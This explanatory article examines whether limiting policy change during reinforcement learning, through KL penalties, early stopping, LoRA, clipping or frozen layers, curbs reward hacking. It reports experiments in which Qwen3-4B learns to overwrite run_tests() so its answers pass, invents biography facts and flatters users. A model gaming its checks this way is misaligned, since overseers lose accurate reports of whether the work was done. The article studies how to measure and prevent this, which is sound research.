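# Does limiting how much a policy can change during reinforcement learning curb reward hacking?

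## Reward hacking and the ways to limit policy change

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a scorer grades them, and training raises the probability of the responses that scored well. If the scorer has a flaw, training can also raise the probability of responses that exploit it, so the score goes up even though the model hasn't done the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

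*Steering RL Training* (2025), a project that grew out of the MATS research training programme, produced reward hacking in Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, by training it on medium and hard Leetcode programming problems with a loophole. A function named run_tests() checked each answer. The prompt mentioned the function's name but did not tell the model that it could replace the function by defining its own run_tests() in its answer. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of responses. After 200 training steps, about 79% of its responses passed only the tests it had written itself, and another 14% solved the problem but still overwrote the tests. The behaviour took hold after about 80 to 100 steps. A copy of the model trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time, so coding practice alone did not produce the behaviour.

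Reward hacking also happens outside programming. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* uses two environments, one where the model can overwrite tests and one built on medical conversations, where part of the reward is for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Qwen3-4B learned to hack in both.

Developers often limit how far training can move a model from where it started, partly in the hope of preventing such outcomes. The untrained Qwen3-4B almost never touched the tests, so a model that stays close to it should rarely touch them either. But the limit might only delay the hack rather than prevent it, and in either case it might block some of the useful learning that the training was meant to produce.

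Current models still differ widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan publishes the results of its own safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), including the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tests cover only finished models, so they can't show which training choices account for the differences.

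### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, the prompt plus the text so far as the state, and a whole response as an episode. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the response.

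1. The policy writes one or more responses to each prompt in a batch, drawing every token at random according to its current probabilities.
2. A scorer gives each response a number. The scorer may be a reward model (a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses), another language model acting as judge, or a program that checks the answer. With a checking program the method goes by the name RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the checker is the verifier.
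3. The training algorithm turns scores into advantages. An advantage is the amount by which a response, or a token within it, did better or worse than expected.
4. The optimizer changes the weights, the model's numerical parameters, so that tokens with positive advantage become more probable and tokens with negative advantage less so. The learning rate scales the size of the change.

The loop then repeats with the changed policy. Because the policy generates its own training data, a hack that scores well in one batch becomes a little more frequent in the next, where it can score well again.

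Two algorithms dominate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward that the policy can expect from any point in a response, and the advantage is the difference between what happened and that prediction. PPO also restrains each update by clipping. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

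$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

with ε often near 0.2. Once the update has raised a good token's probability by 20%, raising it further gains nothing. The comparison is with the policy of the current batch, though, and the next batch sets a new starting point. Twenty-two rises of 20% in a row would take a token from 1% to about 55%.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in the Leetcode experiment, doesn't use a value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which applies equally to each of its tokens. Suppose that one response in a group of 16 (the group size in that experiment) overwrites the tests and scores 1, while the other 15 are honest attempts that fail and score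 0. The hack's advantage is about +3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. If eight of the 16 had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of only +1. If all 16 had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the scores would provide no training signal. GRPO therefore reinforces a success more strongly the rarer it is in its group, whether it is hacked or honest. The untrained model attempts to hack in 0.09% of responses, so if attempts fall evenly across prompts, about one group in 70 contains an attempt.

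### Proxy reward, true reward and Goodhart's law

The score that training maximizes is the proxy reward. The true reward is how well a response serves the intended goal. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes the two as averages over prompts x and the policy's responses y:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[\hat R(x,y)] \quad\text{(proxy)},\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{(true)}.$$

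Nobody can observe the true reward directly, so experimenters choose a stand-in for it. The Leetcode experiment used the complete set of original tests. Other experiments often use a stronger "gold" judge that is not used in training.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the goal. Overoptimization is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. The two often occur together, but either can be absent. Wahi cites a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded. This was hacking without overoptimization, since the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. An inaccurate proxy can also be harmless. One that equals the true reward plus a constant gives every response the wrong score but still ranks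 them all correctly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "over-optimization" differently, for any case where a model learns so much from one reward that its performance elsewhere drops. Symptoms include repeated text and sudden switches of language.

Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In training, this happens through selection. Some responses score high because they are good and others because the scorer overrates them, and an optimizer that uses only the score favours both. The overrated responses may be so rare at first that nobody notices the error. A reward model is also trained on comparisons between fairly ordinary responses, so its scores for strange ones are little better than guesses. The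 main argument for keeping a policy near its starting point is that the scorer is more likely to be right there.

### Measuring change with KL divergence

"Near" needs a unit. The usual one is KL divergence, which compares the policy π with a reference policy, a fixed model that is usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. For one prompt it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

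and developers average it over prompts. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Zero means that the two policies give every response the same probability.

Take a prompt with only two possible outcomes, a hack and an honest attempt. The reference policy hacks 1% of the time and the trained policy 50%. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 1.96-0.34=1.61\text{ nats}.$$

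KL divergence is far from linear in the change in probability. A change from 1% to 2% gives 0.004 nats, from 1% to 10% about 0.14, and from 1% to 99% about 4.5. The order of the two policies also matters. With the reference policy first, the 50% example comes to 0.64 nats instead of 1.61. Lambert calls "KL distance" a colloquialism because of this asymmetry. In reinforcement learning the trained policy normally comes first, which gives the most weight to responses that the policy now gives often and the reference policy almost never gave, such as a newly learned hack.

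The same calculation works for the Leetcode run, where attempts to overwrite the tests rose from 0.09% of responses to about 93%. This gives a KL divergence of 6.3 nats. The trained model's responses surely changed in other ways too, and dividing outcomes into finer categories can't lower a KL divergence, so 6.3 nats is a lower bound for that run, provided both rates hold for the same prompts.

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so developers estimate the KL divergence. They sample responses from the policy, subtract each response's log-probability under the reference policy from its log-probability under the policy, and average the differences. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a per-response figure is larger than a per-token figure by a factor of the response's length, and papers report both kinds.

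### Five kinds of limit

Developers restrict different things when they restrict change.

| Limit | What it bounds | What the developer sets |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Change in the output distribution, measured from the reference policy | The penalty's weight β |
| Early stopping | Number of updates | The step, or the warning sign, at which training ends |
| Small learning rate, clipping | Size of each update | The learning rate; the clip range ε |
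| LoRA | Rank of the change to each chosen weight matrix | The rank r |
| Frozen layers | Which weights can change | The list of layers open to training |

A KL penalty subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward, so a change that adds one nat of divergence is worthwhile only if it raises the proxy reward by more than β. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still use a KL penalty as of 2026. The penalty doesn't cap the divergence, because a large enough gain in proxy reward can outweigh the penalty for any finite divergence. Capping it requires a KL budget, which sets the largest divergence that training may reach.

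LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction BA, so that the layer computes with W + BA. B has r columns and A has r rows, so BA has rank at most r, meaning it can act in at most r independent directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 32 means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6% as many. LoRA does not limit how large those numbers grow. Many developers choose it to save memory, and the limit on rank is a by-product. The Leetcode experiment used LoRA at rank 32 with a learning rate of 0.00007.

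Freezing applies to whole layers, the successive blocks of computation that process a model's input. The developer trains some layers and leaves the rest unchanged.

A single run may well combine a KL penalty, clipping, a low-rank adapter and a fixed number of steps, which makes it hard to attribute a good result to any one of these measures.

### Small changes in weights, large changes in behaviour

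Of the five, only the KL penalty measures the total change in what the model writes. Clipping also uses the model's probabilities, but only compares them from one batch to the next. The others limit the weights or the length of training, and neither closely tracks how much behaviour changes. Wahi describes a similar mismatch for prompts, where a one-line instruction can transform a model's behaviour and a long addition may do little.

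A language model computes a logit for every possible next token, then exponentiates the logits to get probabilities. Adding 4.6 to the logit of a token with a probability of 1% raises that probability to about 50%. The logit is the product of a vector of weights and a vector of activations, the model's internal state at that point in the text. If the activation vector has length 50, changing the weights by a vector of length 0.092 in the same direction raises the logit by 4.6. When the activations are similar across many prompts, as they might be when every prompt ends with the same sentence about run_tests(), the same small change raises the token's logit on all of them. A shift at a single token can also determine the next fifty, because a response that has started to define a test function will very probably finish it.

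Large changes in weights can also produce little or no change in outputs. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes thousands of weights but not the model's outputs. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Training can also alter weights that matter only for unusual inputs. The outputs then change little on the prompts at hand but might change a lot on others.

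Even an exact measure of how much behaviour changes does not measure how much harm the change does. In the two-outcome example, a tenfold rise in hacking, from 1% to 10%, moved the policy 0.14 nats. A policy that learns to open every answer with a new but harmless phrase could easily move further than that without losing any true reward. Wahi makes the general point that a small move can concentrate probability on an exploit already close to the starting policy, while a large one can lead to behaviour that the scorer still scores accurately.

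## How to test whether a limit works

Any limit will lower the hack rate if it is tight enough. With a learning rate of zero, Qwen3-4B would overwrite the tests as rarely as before training, but it would also be no better at programming. So a low hack rate may mean only that the limit kept the model from learning.

A fairer comparison starts with what the developer could have had anyway. Training without the limit produces a series of intermediate models, or checkpoints, and the developer can save them and keep one from before the hacking took hold. The limit adds something only if it beats those checkpoints. It has to raise the reward frontier (the best true reward reached at each amount of KL divergence), and not just stop the run at an earlier point on it. A test could go like this:

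1. Train without the limit, save checkpoints along the way, and measure the true reward, hack rate and KL divergence of each.
2. Train with the limit, changing nothing else, and take the same measurements.
3. Match each checkpoint of the limited run with the unlimited checkpoint that has the same true reward, and compare their hack rates. Also compare true reward at equal KL divergence, if the two runs use the same optimizer.
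4. Repeat both runs with several random seeds.

Suppose that a model solves 12% of the test problems before training. A limited run ends at 15% solved and hacks in 1% of its responses, while the unlimited run ends with a hack rate of 80%. Whether the limit helped depends on the unlimited run's hack rate when it had also reached 15% solved. If that rate was 1%, say at step 60, stopping the unlimited run there would have worked just as well. If it was already 20%, some of the reduction in hacking is due to the limit.

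A limit can be useful even if it only stops the run at a good point, because outside experiments, developers often can't measure the true reward and so don't know which checkpoint to keep. But they also have to choose the strength of the limit without that measurement.

### A gold judge in place of people

This way of testing goes back largely to work at OpenAI by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studies how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Measuring this with people would have taken far more human judgements than anyone could practically collect, so the paper instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge and defined its score as the true reward.

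They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold judge. They used 100,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the response that the gold judge scored higher marked as the better one, and held out 10% of the pairs to check the result. Each small reward model was a proxy whose flaws arose naturally from its smaller size and the limited number of comparisons it was trained on.

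The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, already trained on human-written examples of following instructions. Gao and colleagues raised the proxy reward in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, almost always without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights alone: the model writes n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Picking the best of n also moves the distribution of outputs away from the original policy, by

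$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The best of 1,000 responses is about 5.9 nats away, and the best of 60,000 about 10 nats.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, the response that scored highest on the proxy out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring out of 100 was a confused answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the highest-scoring out of 30,000 was an answer about potholes with a higher gold score than "A sponge". But averages over many prompts gave smooth curves, in which gold reward rose at first and later fell while proxy reward kept rising.

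### The shape of the curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average reward to zero. The gold reward R then followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)\quad\text{(reinforcement learning)},\qquad R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\quad\text{(best-of-}n\text{)}.$$

Each method has its own α and β, which come from fitting the curve to finished runs. Roughly, α describes how much true reward the policy gains per unit of distance at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy comes to predict true reward less well as that distance grows. This β is unrelated to the β that weights a KL penalty.

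The formula for reinforcement learning gives the point where overoptimization begins. The slope of the curve is

$$\frac{dR}{dd}=\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta,$$

which is zero when

$$\ln d^*=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1.$$

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak gold reward of R(d\*) = βd\*. If α = 1 and β = 0.35, values chosen only for illustration, then ln d\* is about 1.86, d\* is about 6.4, and the gold reward peaks at about 2.24, at a KL divergence of about 41 nats. Since the researchers scaled gold scores to have a variance of one, that would be a gain of about 2.24 standard deviations.

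| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.90 | 85% |
| 21 | 4.5 | 2.13 | 95% |
| 41 | 6.4 | 2.24 | 100% |
| 82 | 9.1 | 2.07 | 92% |
| 164 | 12.8 | 1.38 | 61% |
| 303 | 17.4 | 0 | 0% |

The percentages are the same for any positive α and β, as long as the KL divergence is expressed as a multiple of its value at the peak. A run that stops at half the ideal divergence keeps 95% of the possible gain, and one that stops at a quarter keeps 85%. Overshooting costs more. At four times the ideal divergence 39% of the gain has gone, and at about 7.4 times the policy is back where it started. (For best-of-n, the gain is gone at four times.)

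The curve's flat top can also hide a limit's effect in a test. In the example, gold reward is nearly the same at 21 nats as at 82, although the second policy is well into overoptimization. A developer who compares only the final steps of one limited and one unlimited run could easily find similar true rewards and miss the difference, which is visible only across the whole curve.

Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trying several shapes and keeping what fitted. They tested one of them on new data. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula held up. The formula for reinforcement learning is weaker near zero, where its slope is infinite, so it probably doesn't hold for the very small changes that a very tight limit would allow.

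### What does raise the frontier

Larger proxies raised the peak. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same for proxies of all sizes, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. Small changes in β affect the peak a lot because β appears in an exponent. With α still at 1, lowering β from 0.35 to 0.30 moves the peak from 41 to about 106 nats and raises it from 2.24 to about 3.09. Training the proxy on more preference data also helped.

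Gao and colleagues also used the formula to predict the effect of replacing the proxy during training. Suppose developers split the run into k stages of equal distance, and collect fresh preferences and train a new proxy for each stage. If α and β stay the same across stages and the distances d add up, the final gold reward is higher by βd ln k. In the example, a single replacement halfway (k = 2) would add about 1.55 at 41 nats. They didn't run this experiment, and the prediction must fail for very large k, because adding more stages can't raise the gold reward indefinitely.

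It helps to know why gold reward falls at all. Random errors in the proxy can't explain it. Suppose that the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected gain in gold reward is then only a share of the gain in proxy reward:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, only half of every gain in proxy reward is real, but gold reward never goes down, so there would be no reason to stop. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Only errors of this sort give a reason to keep the policy close to its starting point.

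### The result for the KL penalty

To test the penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several penalty weights. If the penalty made training safer, a penalized run should have had more gold reward than an unpenalized one at the same KL divergence. But gold reward at a given divergence did not vary measurably with the penalty weight. A heavier penalty made the run level off at a smaller divergence, so it affected gold reward much as stopping early would.

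At the same KL divergence, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but no higher gold reward, so the gap between proxy and gold reward was wider. A penalty favours whatever raises the proxy reward with the least change to the policy, and some of those gains presumably came from errors in the proxy. A developer who plotted only proxy reward against KL divergence would have concluded that the penalty worked.

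This is the best-known evidence that a KL penalty is just another way to stop early, but it comes from one size of policy and one size of proxy, with PPO at mostly default settings. Gao and colleagues report signs that the result could be particularly sensitive to such settings. The runs without a penalty were also limited, because PPO keeps the policy near its recent versions, which makes its divergence from the starting policy grow much more slowly. This indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

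The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from training. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too. So when training starts to do harm may depend more on the reward model than on the policy. This is weak evidence about much larger policies, because it comes from only two sizes, both small by current standards.

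### Why KL divergence can't compare different optimizers

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and far more before gold reward began to fall. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from where the last one ended, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A limit of 10 nats is therefore not comparable across the two methods. When gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

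They conclude that KL divergence works for comparing runs of one optimizer but not for comparing optimizers. This is a problem for the frontier test, because several of the limits in use change the optimizer itself. A low-rank adapter or a smaller learning rate may change which updates the policy receives as well as when it stops changing.

Suppose that unlimited training adds 10 nats of KL divergence by teaching the policy a harmless opening phrase, and that training with an adapter happens to avoid this. The adapter's curve then lies 10 nats to the left. Where the curves are rising, the adapter has more true reward at every KL divergence, so it seems to raise the frontier even though its peak is no higher and its hack rate at any given true reward is the same. For limits of this kind, it is safer to compare the height of the peak and the hack rate at equal true reward, neither of which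 requires KL divergence.

A gold judge can't reveal every problem. It stands in for people, but the experiment leaves out the error that arises because people's ratings are an imperfect guide to what they want. The gold judge and the proxies were also similar models, and if both overrate the same bad response, the experiment counts it as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues didn't think their policies were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they advise caution about extending the curves to models that are.

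### An environment with a known loophole

Another approach is to leave a specific flaw in the reward and count how often the model exploits it. Wong, Engels and Nanda introduced a Leetcode environment in *Steering RL Training* (December 2025) and describe it in detail in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026).

The training environment has 992 problems, and Qwen3-4B initially failed each one at least once in 16 attempts. At the start of training, the model solved about 20% of them. A response earns 0.5 points if its code compiles and another 3 if run_tests() finds no error, even when the model has written run_tests() itself. A correct solution and a successful hack therefore earn the same 3.5 points, but the hack is easier. By the time hacking broke out, the model was solving about 35% of the problems, so an honest attempt earned roughly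 1.5 points on average.

Wong and colleagues measure programming ability separately, on held-out problems with the loophole closed. When they measure hacking after training, they give the test function one of eleven other names in the prompt, so a model that had only learned to type "run_tests" would get a low hack rate.

To count as working, a limit has to produce less hacking than training without any countermeasure. In the 200-step runs of December 2025, such training ended with a hack rate of 79%. Wong and colleagues later repeated the experiment with ten seeds and 400 steps, and the model hacked in all ten runs.

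These runs limited the policy with both a rank-32 adapter and a KL penalty. The penalty's weight was 0.001 in the 2026 paper and probably the same in December 2025, since the other main settings match. If the penalty is subtracted directly from the reward, a gain of 3 points outweighs it at any divergence below 3,000 nats. At the minimum of 6.3 nats calculated earlier for this hack, the penalty would be 0.0063 points. The experiment therefore shows that a very weak penalty doesn't stop this hack, but it can't show what a much stronger one would do.

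With a known loophole, a program can identify each hack without a gold judge that might share the proxy's mistakes. But the test covers only one flaw, here in one small model that wrote its answers without reasoning first, and a limit might suppress this hack while leaving others untouched. The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Steering RL Training*, a version of the prompt that explained how run_tests() checks the answer ended with a hack rate of about 21%, in the only run with that prompt.

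A test of a limit needs a comparison run without the limit that reliably hacks the reward. Otherwise, every limit would appear to work. Some environments with loopholes produce almost no hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training models with single and repeated tries at each problem, different mixes of exploits and different training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

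### Runs differ by chance

Even when a training recipe reliably leads to hacking, the hacking can start at very different times from run to run. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 305 training runs with the loophole for overwriting tests, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. For eight recipes, they had ten runs each with the larger model, which they repeatedly split into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the worst recipe. Rankings of the eight recipes by onset had a correlation of only 0.67 between the two groups.

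Five runs per setting may therefore be too few to tell whether a limit delays hacking by a fifth, and one run is close to useless. Wong and colleagues also trained on an easier set of problems, where the model could solve 49% at the start. Only 60% of the runs without a countermeasure hacked on this set, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average than on the hard set. At that rate, a limit that did nothing would have a 40% chance of producing one run without hacking and about a 6% chance of producing three in a row. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also names variability between runs as one of the main difficulties.

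Deng and colleagues found that the starting hack rate doesn't determine when reward hacking takes off, since some policies that hacked more before training took longer to reach onset. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per prompt also affected the timing. More responses per prompt could make onset earlier, presumably because the model then samples a rare hack sooner. A comparison between a limited and an unlimited run has to keep all of these factors the same.

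Later onset is also a poor measure of success by itself. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems that should delay hacking, and in real training the average onset was 96.6% later than with four ordinary orderings. But the share of problems that the model solved honestly before onset was only 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the model that a developer would keep was slightly better. Runs that never reach onset are also hard to score, because the hack might have appeared if training had continued. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset in such cases.

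Hack rates from different papers may not be comparable, because the papers define hacks differently. Unlike Wong and colleagues, Deng and colleagues count a response with correct code as a hack if its run_tests() is rigged, for example to accept a function that always returns zero. The model of December 2025 sometimes overwrote the tests even when it had solved the problem, so it could have a hack rate of 79% under Wong and colleagues' definition and up to 93% under Deng and colleagues'.

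### Choosing the measure of true reward

Both kinds of test need a good stand-in for the true reward, because a poor one can hide the damage completely. Wong and colleagues built another environment, in which Qwen3-4B writes short biographies of famous people. The score is the sum of three parts, each between 0 and 1: detail (the number of factual claims, up to 15), correctness (the share of claims that a Wikipedia article supports) and quality. The flawed reward gives detail double weight.

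Models trained on the flawed reward filled their biographies with invented dates, awards and places. Their detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while their correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Models trained with equal weights reached a correctness of 0.49. But the experiment measures performance by weighting all three parts equally, and by that measure the models trained on the flawed reward improved from 0.96 to 1.46. The parts for the models trained with equal weights add up to about 1.40. On a plot of this score against KL divergence, the models trained on the flawed reward would look successful at the end of training, though barely a tenth of their claims had support.

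## What a KL penalty does and how to set it

With a KL penalty, training no longer aims for the highest proxy reward. For each prompt x, it aims for the highest value of

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where r is the proxy reward. For any positive β, exactly one policy achieves this, and there is a short formula for it. A developer can use the formula to work out how far a given β would hold back a given hack if training ran to the end.

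### The policy that training aims for

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, derives the formula by turning the whole objective into a single KL divergence. Start with the policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To compute it, take each response's probability under the reference policy, multiply it by e^(r/β), and divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β ln π\* − β ln π_ref + β ln Z. When this expression replaces r in J, the reference terms cancel and leave

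$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two policies are identical and positive otherwise. So J is highest when π equals π\*.

π\* depends on reward and β only through their ratio. Multiplying all rewards and β by three leaves π\* unchanged, so a value of β from another project means little without that project's reward scale.

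Now take two responses with the same reward. The factor e^(r/β) is the same for both, and so is Z, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

If the verifier accepts both a correct answer and a wrong one, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. The answer that was more common before training therefore stays more common. That is often the correct answer, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes RLVR at this optimum as a filter that raises the total probability of the accepted responses without changing their relative probabilities.

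*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that when β is zero, the reference policy drops out of the objective. Any policy that produces only accepted responses is then optimal, including one whose responses are all hacks. In theory, even a tiny penalty would be enough to favour the reference policy's mix of accepted responses, but in practice its effect could easily be lost in the noise of training.

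### Two prompts

Suppose that the verifier gives a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, and that the reference policy hacks 0.09% of the time, as Qwen3-4B did before its Leetcode training. On the first prompt, the policy never samples a correct answer, so the hack is the only way to earn a reward. On the second, it already gives correct answers 20% of the time. The formula then gives these probabilities:

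| β | First prompt: hack | Second prompt: hack | Second prompt: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.18% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.29% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.44% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.45% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 0.45% | over 99% |

On the second prompt, β changes how often the verifier accepts a response, but hacks make up about 0.45% of accepted responses at every β, because 0.09 is 0.45% of 20.09. On the first prompt, the hack rate reaches 50% at a β of about 0.14, and small changes in β near that value change the rate a lot.

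This suggests that hacking should occur mostly on problems a model can't solve. In the Leetcode run, however, the trained model also overwrote the tests in some responses that solved the problem. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a habit it learns on hard problems can carry over to easy ones.

### How little divergence a hack needs

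The KL divergence needed to raise a hack from 0.09% to 79% is

$$0.79\ln\frac{0.79}{0.0009}+0.21\ln\frac{0.21}{0.9991}\approx 5.35-0.33=5.0\text{ nats}.$$

Picking the best of about 400 responses produces the same KL divergence, 5 nats. Over a 500-token response, that averages 0.01 nats per token, which a developer could easily overlook on a per-token plot. At β = 0.05, the penalty for this change is 0.25, while the gain in reward is 0.79.

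The formula can also be solved for β. If a hack starts at probability a, raises the reward by Δr, and is the only way to earn that reward, keeping it below a probability c requires

$$\beta\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta r}{\ln\dfrac{c\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-c)}}.$$

For a = 0.09%, c = 1% and a gain of 1, β must be at least 0.41. With the Leetcode experiment's gain of 3 points, it must be at least 1.24. A rarer hack can be contained with a smaller β. If the hack starts at one in a million and the gain is 1, β only needs to be about 0.11.

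The penalty limits useful learning in the same way. At β = 0.41, a correct solution that starts at 0.09% also stays below 1%, so the policy can't learn a skill that was initially as rare as the hack. An answer that starts at 20% rises to only about 73%. A developer also has to know a, and can measure it only for hacks that somebody has already thought of. The formula is most useful for checking whether a planned β could stop a known hack.

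### What a penalty guarantees

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a limit on hacking that doesn't require training to reach its optimum. They assume a fixed verifier, a fixed reference policy and exact gradient ascent in very small steps, so the penalized objective never falls. Let p₀ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts at the start. If training starts at the reference policy, the KL divergence K is zero and the objective equals p₀. Later, the objective is p − βK, where p is the current acceptance rate. Since it can't be lower than at the start, and p can't exceed 1,

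$$K\ \le\ \frac{p-p_0}{\beta}\ \le\ \frac{1-p_0}{\beta}.$$

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how far the probability of any fixed set of responses can move. For hacks this means

$$|p_{\text{hack}}-p_{\text{hack, ref}}|\ \le\ \sqrt{K/2}.$$

With an initial acceptance rate of 20% and β = 0.05, K can be as large as 16 nats, so the bound allows the hack probability to change by up to √8, or about 2.8. Since no probability can change by more than 1, the bound rules nothing out. It rules out some changes only when K is below 2 nats, which here requires a β above 0.4. Guaranteeing a rise of at most one percentage point would require a β of about 4,000.

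The bound is loose partly because Pinsker's inequality has to cover every possible set of responses, including ones that start at 50% probability, which makes it crude for rare events. But even a sharper inequality couldn't rule out hacking at β = 0.05, because raising a hack's probability from 0.09% to 100% takes only about 7 nats of KL divergence, well within the 16 allowed. At β = 0.5, the bound on the first prompt allows almost any amount of hacking, while the formula gives a hacking rate of 0.7% at the optimum. A developer who wants to predict the effect of β should therefore use the formula, though it assumes that training reaches the optimum.

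Moya and colleagues stress that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not in which direction. The hack rate is guaranteed to stay low only if the reference policy rarely hacks and the KL bound is small. They also prove that no method relying only on the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses.

### A case where the penalty preserved errors

Li and colleagues tested the filter idea in an environment small enough to compute every probability exactly. The policy, a transformer with about 102,000 parameters, multiplies two digits between 2 and 9. That gives 64 prompts, each with the same 100 possible answers, from "00" to "99". For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct product and, in the main experiment, one specific wrong answer.

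Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a mixture of correct answers, random answers and a few demonstrations of the accepted errors. After this training, it gave the correct answer with an average probability of 0.441. Accepted errors made up 12.8% of its accepted responses, averaged over prompts.

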